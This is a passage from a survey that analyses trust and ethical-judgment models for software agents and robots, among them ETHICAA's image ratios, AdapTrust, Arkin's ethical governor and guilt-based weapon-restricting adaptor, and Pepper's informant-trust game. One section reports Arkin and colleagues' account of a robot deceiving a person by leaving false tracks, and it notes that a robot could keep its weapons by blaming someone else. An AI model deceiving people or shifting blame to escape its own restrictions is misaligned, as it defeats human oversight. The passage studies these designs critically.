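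Cointe and colleagues distinguish three kinds of judgment by how much the judge knows about the agent it is judging. In blind judgment, the judge sees only the action and uses its own beliefs, rules and principles. In fully informed judgment, it replaces all of these with the other agent's, and so reproduces that agent's entire reasoning. In partially informed judgment, the judge may know the other agent's beliefs and desires, as in Robin's revised verdict, or its moral rules, or its principles. Knowing the moral rules is useful when the other agent has special duties. For example, a layman can judge a doctor by the medical code without being bound by it.

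An action conforms only if it is among the best available by the judge's principles, so a harmless action can still fail. If Little John had waited, or had stolen from Prince John as Robin would like to do, Robin would have judged him unethical too, because giving to Paul was possible. The ETHICAA researchers accept this consequence in a later version of the example, where courting Marian is unethical as long as Robin could be giving money to a poor peasant, and becomes ethical once he can't. This may be a reasonable standard for choosing one's own actions, but an agent that applies it to others will judge nearly everyone unethical most of the time.

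### From judgments to an image, and from an image to trust

The 2016 procedure has no trust component. Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues defined a trust indicator in *Building ethical collectives* (2018), but the later *Adaptive reinforcement learning of multi-agent ethically-aligned behaviours* still describes one as a possible long-term objective for the procedure. *Ethics-Based Cooperation in Multi-agent Systems* presented the 2018 model again in 2020.

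Boissier and colleagues follow Castelfranchi and Falcone in treating trust as a disposition to cooperate. To decide whether to trust another agent, the judging agent first builds an image of it, a belief about how well its past conduct meets some standard. An ethical image is based on the strict test that Little John failed. A moral image depends only on whether each action reached a chosen rating, such as "amoral" or better, under a chosen set of moral rules. An agent has one ethical image of each other agent but can have several moral images of it, such as one for honesty and one for care of the environment.

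The judge sorts the actions that it has observed over a period into a set *C* of conforming actions and a set *N* of non-conforming ones. Each action has a weight, which may depend on how long ago it happened or how serious its consequences were. If *w*(*C*) and *w*(*N*) are the total weights of the two sets, the judge computes the ratio

*I* = *w*(*C*) / (*w*(*C*) + *w*(*N*))

*Coopération entre agents autonomes fondée sur l’éthique* (Cointe, 2017) had presented the same ratio a year earlier. The judge then converts *I* into the image, which is one of a few ordered labels, such as improper, neutral and congruent. If the image is high enough, the judge adds the belief that it trusts the other agent, either in general or with respect to the chosen rules.

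Suppose Little John has performed ten actions of equal weight and seven of them conformed, giving him a ratio of 0.7. He falls short of "congruent" in an example by Boissier and colleagues, where the threshold is 0.75, but qualifies in their market demonstration, where it is 0.6.

With equal weights, the ratio is the beta formula without its two imaginary outcomes. A single conforming action therefore gives a ratio of 1, where the beta formula gives 2/3. This makes early images unreliable. Suppose an agent's actions conform at random half the time, and a judge requires a ratio of at least 0.6. The agent has a 50% chance of passing after one observed action, 38% after ten, and about 3% after a hundred.

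Boissier and colleagues use an agent's ethics to guide how it judges others with short records. Judging is itself an action, so the agent's ethics can apply to it. An agent may regard it as wrong to judge others before it has observed enough of their conduct. It may also value tolerance, and accept a lower moral rating until the record is long enough. This tolerance treats newcomers more generously than the beta formula does.

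These agents represent forgiveness by giving recent actions more weight, as Jøsang and Ismail's forgetting factor does. Suppose an agent breaks the rules eight times and then keeps them four times. With equal weights, its ratio of conforming actions to all actions is 0.33. With a forgetting factor of 0.5, the ratio is 0.94, so the agent has redeemed itself. But the same factor lowers the ratio from 0.67 to 0.06 for an agent that keeps the rules eight times and then breaks them four times. People who forgive usually let go of old wrongs without forgetting old kindnesses. To imitate them, a designer would have to discount only the violations.

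When an agent represents trust as a belief, its moral rules can refer to it. For example, the value of responsibility may require an agent to delegate tasks only to those it trusts ethically. Another suggested rule makes it immoral to be dishonest towards an agent trusted as honest. Such rules connect experience to moral decisions, because whether they permit an action depends on what others have done. The honesty rule does not protect a stranger who has not yet earned trust, so a designer would need another rule against lying to strangers.

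### Traders in a simulated market

Boissier and colleagues demonstrated the model in a simulated stock market, where software agents buy and sell shares in companies. Every minute, the agents receive the trading volume, the closing price and the average price over the last 20 and 40 minutes. They also receive a band that extends two standard deviations on either side of the average.

Some of the traders are "zero-intelligence" agents, which place random orders on either one asset or all assets to imitate the noise of a real market. The others are ethical agents, which use a simple strategy to decide which trades they want. They buy when the 20-minute average is above the 40-minute average and sell when it is below, and they do the reverse if the price leaves the band.

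The ethical agents then apply moral rules to these trades, using information about what each company does and which standards it meets. One company generates nuclear power, and another makes electrical infrastructure and holds an FSC label, a certificate for responsible forestry. The value "environment" includes narrower values, such as promoting renewable energy and reporting on environmental impact, and under one moral rule, trades that support this value are moral. With the settings in the demonstration, trading the labelled company's shares is moral, while trading the nuclear company's shares is both moral and immoral, so the agent needs its ranked principles to resolve the conflict.

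Whenever a purchase matches a sale, the agents receive a message and update their images of the traders involved. All actions have equal weight. A ratio below 0.4 is improper, one from 0.4 up to 0.6 is neutral, and anything higher is congruent. When a trader's image reaches the judge's threshold, the judge begins to trust that trader.

The reported simulation had three groups of ethical agents with different theories of the good, and one ethical agent judged all the others. The agents that shared the judge's ethics stayed at similar ratios. Agents that could trade only an asset the judge approved or disapproved of stayed at exactly 1 or 0. All the others drifted slowly towards a value that depended on their behaviour.

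These results show little more than that the program works as designed. Boissier and colleagues do not report the number of agents, how well the images predicted later conduct, or whether a judge that acted on its trust did better than one that trusted everybody.

The perfect ratios also expose a weakness. An agent that places random orders for a single approved share has no opportunity to do wrong in the judge's eyes, so it earns a ratio of 1 and the judge's trust without having any ethics. If it were then given a portfolio that included the nuclear company, it would trade those shares at random too. Profitable trades that an agent declined on moral grounds would be better evidence of its ethics, but the image counts only executed trades.

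### Telling disagreement from misconduct

A low ratio can mean that an agent behaves badly, or merely that it differs from the judge. Boissier and colleagues acknowledge that their two sets of actions cannot show why the judge finds another agent unethical. The two agents may have different principles, moral rules or views of the facts.

Their Sherwood Forest examples show that the result can be lopsided. Little John thinks it immoral to steal from the poor, and Friar Tuck thinks it immoral to steal from anyone. If Friar Tuck follows his own rule, he also follows Little John's, so Little John has no complaint about him. But when Little John robs a rich man, Friar Tuck sees a violation. Little John may not notice that they disagree, because he can't tell from Friar Tuck's record whether the friar objects to all theft or only to theft from the poor. He would have to see what the friar does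 when given the chance to rob a rich man.

The ETHICAA papers imply that agents should make better-informed judgments. Robin stopped condemning Little John once he took Little John's beliefs into account. This works well for disagreements about facts, which are a poor reason to judge someone immoral, though they may be a good reason not to let him choose who receives the money.

Fully informed judgment is less satisfactory when agents disagree about values. Robin would check whether the Sheriff of Nottingham follows the Sheriff's own ethics, so a sheriff who believes in taxing the poor, and taxes them, would pass. Because the test measures only consistency, an agent can pass it and still be a dangerous partner.

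Integrity, as Mayer and colleagues define it, requires adherence to principles that the trustor accepts. A judge can test adherence through fully informed judgment, and can use its own moral rules to test whether the principles are acceptable. A sheriff who sincerely believes in taxing the poor would pass only the first test. A Merry Man who robbed a peasant would fail both, because he would be breaking his own band's rules as well as Robin's. Robin has reason to distrust both men, but he can predict only the Sheriff's behaviour from the man's own code. ETHICAA's notation can represent this difference, because each image records whose knowledge the judge used to build it.

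All of this assumes that the judge knows what the other agent believes. In the Robin Hood program, the researchers copied Little John's beliefs into Robin's reasoning. Cointe and colleagues mention perception and communication as possible sources of this information, but leave how agents share their beliefs outside the scope of the paper. An agent accused of misconduct has a motive to say that it misunderstood the situation. If Little John were skimming money for his friend Peter, he would also say that he had thought Peter was poor. Robin can accept this excuse only if he already trusts Little John's word, which is part of what the judgment was meant to establish.

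Robin could look for other evidence, such as whether Little John had mentioned Peter's poverty before the gift, or whether Little John's mistakes always benefit the same people. The model includes neither check and does not reason about intentions. The market demonstration doesn't test informed judgment either, since the judge measured every trader against its own ethics.

Boissier and colleagues also raise the possibility of judging agents by the groups they belong to. If Friar Tuck joins the Merry Men, the Sheriff may think worse of him without having seen him do anything new. Membership of a group with a known code is evidence of what an agent is likely to do. But this kind of judgment could also lead an agent to distrust a whole group for the acts of a few, and a member who joined for other reasons would have to overcome a bad image that he did nothing to earn.

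### The judge's own rules stay fixed

A disagreement may also mean that the judging agent is wrong, but the trust model cannot conclude this because it revises only the agent's beliefs about others. If nine out of ten agents act against one of Robin's moral rules, he forms a bad image of each of the nine and keeps the rule. Boissier and colleagues recognise that an agent's ethics may need to change over its lifetime, and list this among the open questions for groups of ethical agents.

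Some other systems do learn their rules. *A Logic-based Multi-agent System for Ethical Monitoring and Evaluation of Dialogues* (2021) describes a program that checks whether a customer-service chat agent answers its clients ethically. The program learns its rules from case scenarios and codes of conduct by inductive logic programming, a method of learning logical rules from examples, and can use them to explain its verdicts. It judges only particular answers, though, and would need a further step to turn those verdicts into trust in whoever gave the answers.

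The two approaches are hard to combine because an ETHICAA agent trusts mostly agents whose conduct already agrees with its moral rules. If it revised those rules by learning from the agents it trusts, they would have little to teach it, and the agents who could correct a mistaken rule would be the ones with bad images. It could then become more confident in its mistakes as it gained experience. To avoid this, it would need some evidence of others' good judgment that doesn't depend on their agreeing with it, such as whether their actions led to harm.

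### Revising the trust model

The agent can also revise how it computes trust. Koster (2012), in *Trust Alignment and Adaptation*, starts from the observation that trust is subjective. Two people with the same information about someone's behaviour may reasonably disagree about whether to trust him because their goals and values differ. A trust model fixed in advance does not account for these differences.

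In Koster's AdapTrust method, an agent's beliefs and goals determine the priority it gives each factor in its trust calculation, and these priorities set the parameters of its trust model. For example, the model might take a weighted average of a courier's scores for punctuality (0.9) and careful handling (0.5). A hospital agent that needs blood urgently might give punctuality a weight of 0.8, which makes the courier's overall score 0.82. If the agent is sending a fragile instrument for repair, it might reverse the weights, and the same record would then produce a score of 0.58. Both scores are valid because the agent's priorities differ between the two tasks.

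Koster showed that three existing trust models, including the beta reputation system, could fit into this framework. Agents can also explain their scores to each other in terms of their priorities, and justify those priorities by their beliefs and goals. An adviser can then adjust its trust model to suit the agent asking for advice. In Koster's simulations, this worked better than the best existing system for arguing about trust.

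AdapTrust was not designed for moral judgment, but ETHICAA's model has parameters of the same kind, including the weights of actions, the boundaries between labels and the choice of moral rules for an image. An agent that could reason about them might demand a stricter standard of honesty from an accountant than from a gardener. It might also deceive itself. If its goals can change its standards, an agent that badly wants a bargain may lower the priority of honesty just when a swindler offers the best price. ETHICAA's idea that judging is itself open to moral judgment offers a possible safeguard, since a moral rule could forbid the agent from relaxing its standards because it stands to gain. (This combination is hypothetical.)

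Koster also tested another way of coping with subjectivity, and the results are relevant to ETHICAA's difficulty with disagreement. In these simulations, agents shared their evaluations of others but based them on different criteria. A method designed to filter out deceptive informants treated differing evaluations as deceptive and discarded nearly all the reports, which left the agent about as well off as if nobody had communicated. Simply correcting each informant's ratings by their average difference from the agent's own gave a significant improvement.

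The simple correction lost its advantage over filtering when informants could lie. Koster's method performed best, even with liars, because it learned how each informant's ratings depended on the circumstances of an interaction. But it requires many interactions that both agents have observed, and it fails if the liars also misdescribe the circumstances. The experiments concern ratings of performance rather than moral verdicts, but they suggest that an agent with enough shared experience could learn what another agent means by "unethical" before deciding whether to believe that agent.

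### Trust among emotional agents

*Trust from Ethical Point of View* (Tariverdi, 2024) adds psychology to its model of trust. In its simulation, agents represent humanitarian organisations that must divide limited resources between areas hit by a disaster. The agents have personalities, friendships, eight emotions and a memory of past interactions. They can conform to their peers' opinions or react against them, and they rely more on emotion and rules of thumb when they have too much to process.

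One of the model's eight emotions is called trust, but it is separate from each agent's level of trust in the others, which reflects how reliable they have been in past interactions. The distinction is useful because an agent can feel confident without having learned anything new about its partners.

Tariverdi ran the simulation for 5,000 steps, with a news event at step 2,500 and a change in the environment at step 4,000. Average trust fluctuated throughout, which Tariverdi interprets as agents continually reassessing their partners. The paper reports that both events notably affected trust and opinions, but it includes no comparison run without them, so their effects are hard to separate from fluctuations that would have happened anyway. It also gives no formula for updating trust, although the code is public. Tariverdi acknowledges that the model simplifies human trust and still needs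 to be checked against real data.

The connection with ethics comes mostly from the philosophical part of the paper. Tariverdi lists five situations in which trust is rational: the trustee is a friend, shares the trustor's interest in the outcome, has shown a minimum of moral integrity, is under supervision, or has been reliable in the past. Tariverdi regards past reliability as one of the weaker grounds, since someone with a good record can still betray you. Yet the simulation's trust level measures past reliability, and the paper doesn't explain how an agent would recognise integrity in another. A useful experiment would have one organisation repeatedly break its promises for selfish reasons and another break them just as often because its trucks got stuck in mud. If the agents came to trust both equally, their trust would reflect reliability and not moral conduct.

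## A military robot design that restricts itself after unexpected harm

The models in the previous section evaluate other agents, but an agent can also have reason to rely less on itself. *An ethical adaptor* (Arkin and Ulam, 2009) presents a prototype that restricts an armed robot's use of its own weapons. After an attack, the adaptor compares the actual harm with the expected harm. If the actual harm was worse, the adaptor raises a number called guilt. As guilt rises, the robot loses the use of its weapons, starting with the most destructive.

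The adaptor belongs to a larger design that Ronald Arkin's laboratory at Georgia Tech developed for the US Army Research Office. His final report to the Army, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009), calls it a proof-of-concept demonstration, and it has run only in simulation.

### The check before an attack

A separate component, the ethical governor, checks every proposed attack in advance. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2012) describes both components. The governor stores prohibitions from the laws of war and obligations from the rules of engagement, the orders that state when force is required. The robot may fire only if no prohibition applies and at least one obligation does. The governor then searches for the weapon and the angle of attack most likely to neutralise the target with little damage to anything else.

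In one simulated test, a drone finds enemy soldiers at a funeral in an area where it is allowed to attack. The governor blocks the attack because a cemetery counts as a protected cultural landmark.

These rules stay the same however many attacks the robot has made. But the governor also estimates the collateral damage of each attack, and the adaptor uses that estimate after the attack.

### How guilt accumulates

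For each type of harm, the adaptor compares the actual damage *d* with the estimate *d̂*. If *d* − *d̂* is larger than a set tolerance, which may be zero, it adds to the robot's guilt:

Added guilt = *a* × (*β* − *θ*)

Here *β* is the seriousness of what happened, *θ* is a threshold that the designers set for each robot before the mission, and *a* is a scaling factor. The factor is 1 for missions of low military importance, 0.75 for medium and 0.5 for high. The adaptor calculates *β* by adding a weighted sum of four quantities to a term for operator input, so criticism from an operator also raises guilt.

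| What the adaptor counts | Weight |
|---|---|
| Friendly casualties | ∞ |
| Noncombatant casualties | 1 |
| Noncombatant casualties beyond those that the target's military importance allowed | 50 |
| Damage to civilian buildings beyond that allowance | 25 |

Each class of weapon has its own guilt threshold, which is lower for more destructive weapons. When total guilt passes a threshold, the robot can't use that class of weapon for the rest of the mission. If guilt reaches its maximum, the robot can't use any weapons, though it can still do reconnaissance.

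The robot's guilt level never falls during a mission. The robot gets its weapons back only after a review on its return, or if an operator overrides the adaptor, explicitly accepts responsibility and submits to an outside review. Arkin told Communications of the ACM that when the robot refuses to engage a target and the operator insists, two people have to sign off.

### The simulation

In the published simulation, an unmanned rotorcraft patrols between two areas where it may attack enemy soldiers. It carries guided bombs, Hellfire missiles and a chain gun, each in its own weapon class. The mission has medium importance and the maximum guilt is 100. Arkin and colleagues chose these values arbitrarily and warn that they are not recommendations for a real system.

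The rotorcraft bombs an enemy unit in the first area, expecting no civilian casualties and no excessive damage to buildings. Ground forces then discover that the bomb killed two noncombatants, and the robot itself sees that the blast badly damaged a civilian building. The adaptor calculates

0.75 × [(0 × ∞) + (2 × 1) + (1 × 50) + (1 × 25)] = 57.75

This guilt level is above the threshold for bombs, so the robot attacks its next target with missiles. It underestimates the harm to noncombatants again, guilt reaches 100, and the adaptor disables every weapon. Arkin and colleagues do not give the size of the second increase, but it must have been at least 42.25.

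A designer would have to resolve two issues with the calculation. Zero times infinity is undefined, so a program would have to handle friendly casualties separately. The third quantity is supposed to be the number of deaths beyond those allowed, which would be two here if none were allowed, but the calculation uses 1 because it treats the error as an underestimate "of a single magnitude". Counting the deaths instead would give 95.25, which would nearly disarm the robot after one attack.

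### Guilt as falling trust in oneself

Arkin and colleagues describe guilt as a variable that changes the robot's behaviour, not as a trust score, and they deny that the robot feels anything. Rising guilt can still be interpreted as falling trust in the robot's own judgment, and this interpretation fits the mechanism well. The robot relies on its own estimate of harm when it chooses a weapon. An estimate that proves too low counts as a bad outcome, and the robot then has less freedom to act on its estimates. If trust is defined as 1 − guilt/100, it falls from 1 to 0.42 after the first attack and to 0 after the second.

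Unlike the beta formula, this score ignores good outcomes. A robot that badly underestimates the harm in two attacks loses its weapons, whether those were its only attacks or it estimated the harm correctly in 98 others. The beta formula would give 1/4 in the first case and 99/102, or about 0.97, in the second. Guilt therefore measures accumulated unexpected harm more than reliability, and a robot on a long mission is more likely to accumulate enough to lose its weapons.

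The adaptor also doesn't correct the estimates. Switching from bombs to missiles helps if the first error came from misjudging the bomb's blast, but if the robot failed to notice people near the target, a missile can kill them too. The planned review after a mission could add prohibitions to the governor, but Arkin and colleagues had not implemented it.

### The case for adjusting in one direction

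Arkin and colleagues defend the adaptor mainly by arguing that uncertain or inaccurate outcomes can only make the robot less destructive. Many of the adaptor's parameters are guesses, but a bad guess only makes the robot give up its weapons too early or too late, and never gives it weapons it didn't have.

A score that could rise as well as fall would be riskier. A robot that had lost its bombs might regain them after a run of attacks in open country that caused no unexpected harm, just before it reached a crowded town. Its good record might also be partly wrong, since an attack looks like a success whenever nobody notices the victims. Under the one-way rule, a person has to decide whether to restore the robot's weapons.

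A robot can also be more cautious than a soldier. Dakota Digital Academy's *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* argues that a robot does not fear for its own safety, so it can hold its fire when in doubt, while a person might have to shoot in self-defence.

The override weakens this protection. The one-way rule restricts the robot but not its operators, who are most likely to want the weapons back when a mission is going badly.

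### Where the adaptor falls short

IEET's *Could Artificial Morals and Emotions Make Robots Safer?* objects that such software acts only after the weapon has committed an atrocity. The objection is correct. In the simulation, noncombatants die in both attacks before the robot loses all its weapons. The governor is supposed to prevent the first mistake, and the adaptor can only limit later ones.

Holding fire can also do harm. The governor always permits the robot to do nothing, and the adaptor assesses damage only after the robot has fired. If enemy soldiers kill the villagers a disarmed robot was sent to protect, the robot's own assessment adds no guilt. An enemy who understood the rule could disarm the robot by hiding civilians near its targets. Arkin and Ulam believe their methods could extend to eldercare, where this problem would be worse. A care robot that stopped lifting patients after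 bruising one might leave the next patient on the floor.

Guilt also depends on how inaccurate the robot's estimate of harm was, rather than on how wrong the action was. Suppose the robot estimates that an attack on an important target will kill twenty noncombatants, the governor permits it, and twenty die. Guilt does not rise, because the harm matches the estimate. If the robot had estimated no deaths and killed two people, without damaging any buildings, its guilt would have risen by 39 on the simulated mission. It makes sense for the governor to determine whether twenty deaths are acceptable, but the guilt level will never show whether the governor's standard is too lax.

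The scaling factor makes this worse because it reduces the robot's guilt when military importance is high, even though importance has already affected how much harm the adaptor treats as allowed. For the same deaths, the first attack in the simulation would add 77 to the robot's guilt on a mission of low importance but 38.5 on one of high importance.

The adaptor can respond only to harm that somebody detects. In the simulation, ground forces found the two dead noncombatants, while the robot saw only the damaged building. Without the ground forces, guilt would have risen by 18.75 instead of 57.75. A robot whose faulty camera misses people before an attack may also miss their bodies afterwards, and its estimate of zero casualties would then appear correct.

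### Situations that demand trust

Arkin's laboratory also studied trust between robots and people. Wagner and Arkin (2011) wanted a robot to recognise situations in which it has to trust somebody. They define trust as the trustor's belief that the trustee will act in a way that reduces a risk the trustor has taken.

Wagner and Arkin's method uses outcome matrices from interdependence theory, a branch of social psychology. An outcome matrix shows what each party gains or loses under every combination of their actions. Their main example is the trust fall, a team-building exercise in which one person leans back and relies on another to catch him. The trustor's outcomes are as follows.

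| Trustor's choice | Trustee catches him | Trustee does not catch him |
|---|---|---|
| Lean back | 6 | −6 |
| Stay upright | 0 | 0 |

The algorithm says that a situation demands trust if it meets four conditions:

- The trustee does not act before the trustor.
- If the trustor takes the trusting action, the outcome depends heavily on the trustee. (Here the difference is 12.)
- If the trustor doesn't take it, the outcome depends little on the trustee. (Here the difference is 0.)
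- The trustor prefers fulfilled trust to not trusting, and not trusting to broken trust. (Here 6 > 0 > −6.)

To actually trust, the trustor must also think the trustee is likely enough to do what is expected of it, and must then take the trusting action.

The algorithm outputs only yes or no, but the same matrix can be used to calculate how much trust is needed. If the trustee catches the trustor with probability *p*, leaning back has an expected payoff of 6*p* − 6(1 − *p*), which is better than staying upright when *p* is above 1/2. If the floor were concrete and a fall had a payoff of −60 instead of −6, *p* would have to be above 10/11, or about 0.91. A trust score of 0.75 would justify leaning back in the original case but not over concrete.

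Wagner and Arkin tested the algorithm on five standard situations from a published atlas. They arbitrarily required a difference of more than 6 for the trusting action and less than 6 for the alternative. The table gives the trustor's outcomes.

| Situation | Trusts, and trustee keeps trust | Trusts, and trustee breaks it | Does not trust | Demands trust? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 13 | 6 | 6 or 6 | no |
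| Competitive | 6 | 0 | 12 or 6 | no |
| Trust | 12 | 0 | 8 or 4 | yes |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 8 | 0 | 12 or 4 | no |
| Chicken | 12 | 0 | 8 or 4 | yes |

The cooperative situation doesn't demand trust because the trustor can't lose anything by trusting. Wagner and Arkin regard the Prisoner's Dilemma as a borderline case. They say it would demand trust if the 8 became 9 and the limits on the two differences became 8 and 9. But these changes satisfy only the second and third conditions. The fourth still fails because a player who exploits a cooperative partner gets 12.

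The algorithm gives an odder result for Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. With these numbers, the "trusting" driver keeps going and counts on the other to swerve. The other's choice does put him at risk, but most people would call this a threat rather than trust. The algorithm detects dependence on another party but does not check whether that party is a friend.

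Wagner and Arkin describe this test as intuitive evidence and say that a better test would compare the algorithm's answers with people's. They refer to Wagner's *The Role of Trust and Relationships in Human-Robot Social Interaction* (2009) for tests on physical robots. In a preliminary experiment, Wagner (2012) used an economic game to compare a robot that could recognise a person's signals of trust with one that could not. Wagner, Robinette and Howard later reported in *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* (2019) that their experiments partly supported the framework and partly conflicted with it.

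### Two parts that were never joined

The 2012 paper by Arkin and colleagues discusses outcome matrices and guilt but does not connect them. It uses the matrices mainly for deception. In this account, a robot should consider deceiving a person when their interests conflict and the robot's outcome depends heavily on what the person does. For example, a robot hiding from an enemy in the left of three corridors might leave muddy tracks leading to the middle one. The adaptor's checks would not respond to this deception because they measure only casualties and damage to buildings.

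The final report to the Army lists the governor, the adaptor and a responsibility advisor for operators, but no trust component. The 2012 paper comes closest to a combination in a research plan for protecting people's dignity, in which a robot would have both moral emotions and a model of its human partner's feelings.

Suppose an observer on the ground tells the robot that a building is empty, and the robot must decide whether to rely on his report and fire. Firing is the trusting action because its outcome depends on whether he is right. If there were people inside, the adaptor would raise the robot's guilt even though the observer made the mistake. If the robot also kept a trust score for the observer, it could rely less on him as well as on itself. But if blaming him also reduced its guilt, the robot could keep its weapons by blaming someone else.

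## Robots that learn whose word to believe

A robot that relied on the observer in the last example would need a way to learn whether his reports are true. *Would a robot trust you?* (Vinanzi, Patacchiola and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot that learns this about the people it meets. The robot plays a game that psychologists first used with small children.

### The sticker game

In the original experiment, Vanderbilt and colleagues (2011) showed 90 children aged three to five a video of an adult looking for a sticker in one of two boxes. A second adult advised the first, either as a helper, who pointed to the right box, or as a tricker, who pointed to the wrong one. The same helper or tricker then advised the child. Only the five-year-olds could tell helpers from trickers, which the researchers attributed to a more mature theory of mind, the ability to see that others have beliefs and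 intentions different from one's own.

Vinanzi and colleagues put a humanoid robot called Pepper in the child's place. A person sits across the table, puts a sticker on one of two marked spots and tells the robot where to look. For the first six rounds with each person, the robot always follows the advice and checks whether the sticker is there. After that, it decides for itself whether to follow the advice. It recognises faces, so it can keep a separate record for each person.

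### One network for each informant

Each record is a small Bayesian network, a set of variables linked by conditional probabilities. The four variables are where the informant believes the sticker is, where he points, where the robot believes it is, and where the robot looks. The informant's belief affects where he points. His pointing and the robot's belief both affect where the robot looks.

The robot fills in the probabilities by counting. The published figures match the beta formula, applied to each spot separately. In the first six rounds, a helper points to the left spot three times and the sticker is there every time, so the probability that he believes what he indicates is (3 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 0.8. For a tricker it is 0.2. (The paper describes a method that would give 1 and 0, so the program probably adds imaginary outcomes.)

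The robot has no belief of its own about where the sticker is, so it decides where to look by averaging over two cases. If its belief agreed with the helper's advice, it would follow the advice with a probability of 0.8. If its belief disagreed, the probability would be 0.5, because it has never experienced a disagreement with him. The average is 0.65. The same calculation gives 0.35 for a tricker, so the robot looks in the other spot.

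The robot adds each later round to the informant's record and recalculates. Its judgment of him changes when the bad rounds outnumber the good ones, or the reverse. A helper who became a tricker after six honest rounds would have to mislead the robot seven times before it stopped following his advice.

Vinanzi and colleagues also ran a version with an immature theory of mind, in which the robot assumes that informants always believe what they say. This robot gave trickers 0.65 as well and followed their misleading advice, as the younger children did. The match is weaker evidence about children than it looks, because the researchers built the error into how the robot records each round. They also told each informant either to help every time or to mislead every time, and they do not report how many people took part.

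The network includes the informant's belief so that the robot can distinguish deception from an honest mistake. But the mature version records all wrong advice as deception, so it would classify a nurse who misread a chart as deceptive. No informant in the experiment made an honest mistake.

*A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023) describes a later experiment in which Patacchiola and colleagues had another humanoid robot, iCub, learn the names of objects. Two informants gave different names to things the robot already knew, such as a ball and a cup, so it could tell which informant was reliable. They then named something new, and the robot had to learn the reliable informant's word for it. According to the review, the results agreed with data from children.

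### A first guess about strangers

When Pepper meets somebody new, it builds a network for him from memories of other people. It first calculates how memorable each past round is:

*v* = |*I* − *H*| / (*t* + 1)

Here *I* is how surprising the round was given that informant's record, *H* is the average surprise of the record, and *t* is the time that has passed. The robot discards rounds with a *v* of 0.005 or less. It keeps one copy of each round with a *v* up to 0.3, two copies up to 0.6, and three copies above that. A betrayal by a trusted informant therefore counts for more than another piece of good advice. If a record contains five honest rounds and one lie, and the robot keeps one copy of each honest round and three of the lie, lies make up three eighths of what it remembers instead of one sixth.

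Taken literally, the formula also makes the robot forget its rounds with perfectly consistent informants. If a helper was honest in all six rounds, three at each spot, every round is exactly as surprising as the average, so *v* is 0 and the robot forgets all six. The simulated robot did learn from groups that contained only helpers, so either its rounds were less evenly balanced or the program doesn't follow the formula exactly.

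The robot then draws five rounds at random from these copies and adds a mirror image of each, with the sticker in the other spot. These ten rounds form the stranger's starting record. Vinanzi and colleagues found that too few rounds made the robot gullible and too many made it stubborn. They chose ten to give it a "firm but changeable prejudice".

They tested this in simulation with five groups of eight informants, ranging from eight helpers to eight trickers. After each group, they generated 100 first guesses and converted each into a trust factor between −1 and 1. Robots tended to trust a stranger if most of their past informants had been helpful, and to distrust him if most had been misleading. Vinanzi and colleagues report these results only as a histogram, without exact rates. They say this exactly mimics the stage of infancy in which, according to the psychologist Erik Erikson, children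 learn trust or mistrust from the care they receive, but they did not compare the robot with infants.

### When a first guess becomes prejudice

A robot can do much less checking if it borrows experience with similar programs. The meal robot in the care home needed eight confirmations before it relied on the kitchen program. If it had started with ten good outcomes borrowed from similar programs, the beta formula would have given 11/12, and the robot could have relied on the kitchen program from the first day.

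With ten bad outcomes instead, the robot would have needed 98 confirmations in a row. A person in that position would struggle to earn its trust because of what others had done. People could also cause the error deliberately, with eight accomplices behaving honestly so that the robot believes a ninth.

Pepper bases its first guess about a stranger on everyone it has met, so the guess doesn't depend on what the stranger looks like. A designer might want a more precise guess. If temporary nurses are often wrong because they can't open the patients' files, a robot should be careful with the next temporary nurse. But a robot that looks for resemblances between people will also find meaningless ones.

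Suppose that one informant in five is misleading, regardless of clothing, and that the robot has met five people in green uniforms. There is about a 6% chance that at least three of them misled it, and it would then expect the next person in green to mislead it too. If the robot tracked 20 irrelevant features, such as accents and beards, and had met five people with each, the chance of at least one false stereotype would be about 70%, assuming that the features are independent.

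More experience would correct the stereotype only if the robot kept testing it. In the sticker game, the robot always tests it, because looking in either spot reveals where the sticker was. A hospital robot should keep checking some reports from people in green. Its designers should let it use a feature only if they can explain why that feature would affect reliability.

### From stickers to consent

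In a moral decision system, an informant's report might concern a patient's wishes, injuries or consent, and a wrong first guess about the informant could change the verdict. Suppose a chaplain tells the robot that the patient's refusal of an antibiotic is fully autonomous, and the robot has never met the chaplain. If the robot bases his initial trust score on ten honest reports from other informants, the score is 11/12. Averaging the verdicts as before then gives 1.53 for accepting the refusal and 0.76 for trying again. If the ten reports were misleading, his score is 1/12, accepting gets −0.55, and the robot presses the patient, even though the patient and the chaplain are the same. Starting from that lower score, the chaplain would have to be right 17 times in a row before the robot recommended accepting the refusal.

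The low score also makes the robot believe the opposite of what the chaplain says. In the sticker game, a consistent liar is as useful as a helper, because the sticker is always where he doesn't point. In the same way, the chaplain's score of 1/12 makes the robot nearly certain that the patient is merely frightened. This would be dangerous with consent. If a known liar said that a patient had not consented to an operation, a robot that reversed his statements would conclude that she had. It would be safer for the robot to ignore his report and ask her.

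Some reports are also hard to check. A robot can examine a reported injury, but it may never learn whether a refusal was fully autonomous, in which case it has no outcome to use in updating the informant's score.

Learning whom to believe about facts does not change a robot's moral rules, and learning from people who say what is right is a separate problem. Pepper has no moral rules in the game, and if it supplied facts to Pontier and Hoorn's reasoner, the reasoner's weights for autonomy, harm and benefit would stay the same. The reasoner wrongly accepts a partly autonomous refusal that will do moderate harm, and it would make that mistake every time even if its informants were perfectly reliable.

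### What to observe in a human teammate

A robot that works alongside people also has to judge whether they can and will do their part. *Assessing Artificial Trust in Human-Agent Teams* (Centeio Jorge, Tielman and Jonker, 2022) divides a machine's trust in a teammate into beliefs about competence and willingness. The traits behind these are ability, benevolence and integrity, which the paper takes from Mayer and colleagues. The machine can't see these traits, so it has to infer them from behaviour. The paper suggests speed as a sign of ability, favouring one teammate as a sign of benevolence towards that teammate, and keeping commitments as a sign of integrity. Willingness may also depend on how much effort the person expects a task to take and how much reward they expect from it.

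Centeio Jorge, Jonker and Tielman (2024), in *How Should an AI Trust its Human Teammates?*, looked for these signs in 54 people who spent ten minutes fetching products in a virtual supermarket. Two software agents made requests, and the player chose which one to help. A player could lie by reporting a product as collected when it wasn't. The lie earned the player ten points, the same as a real delivery, but took five points from the team.

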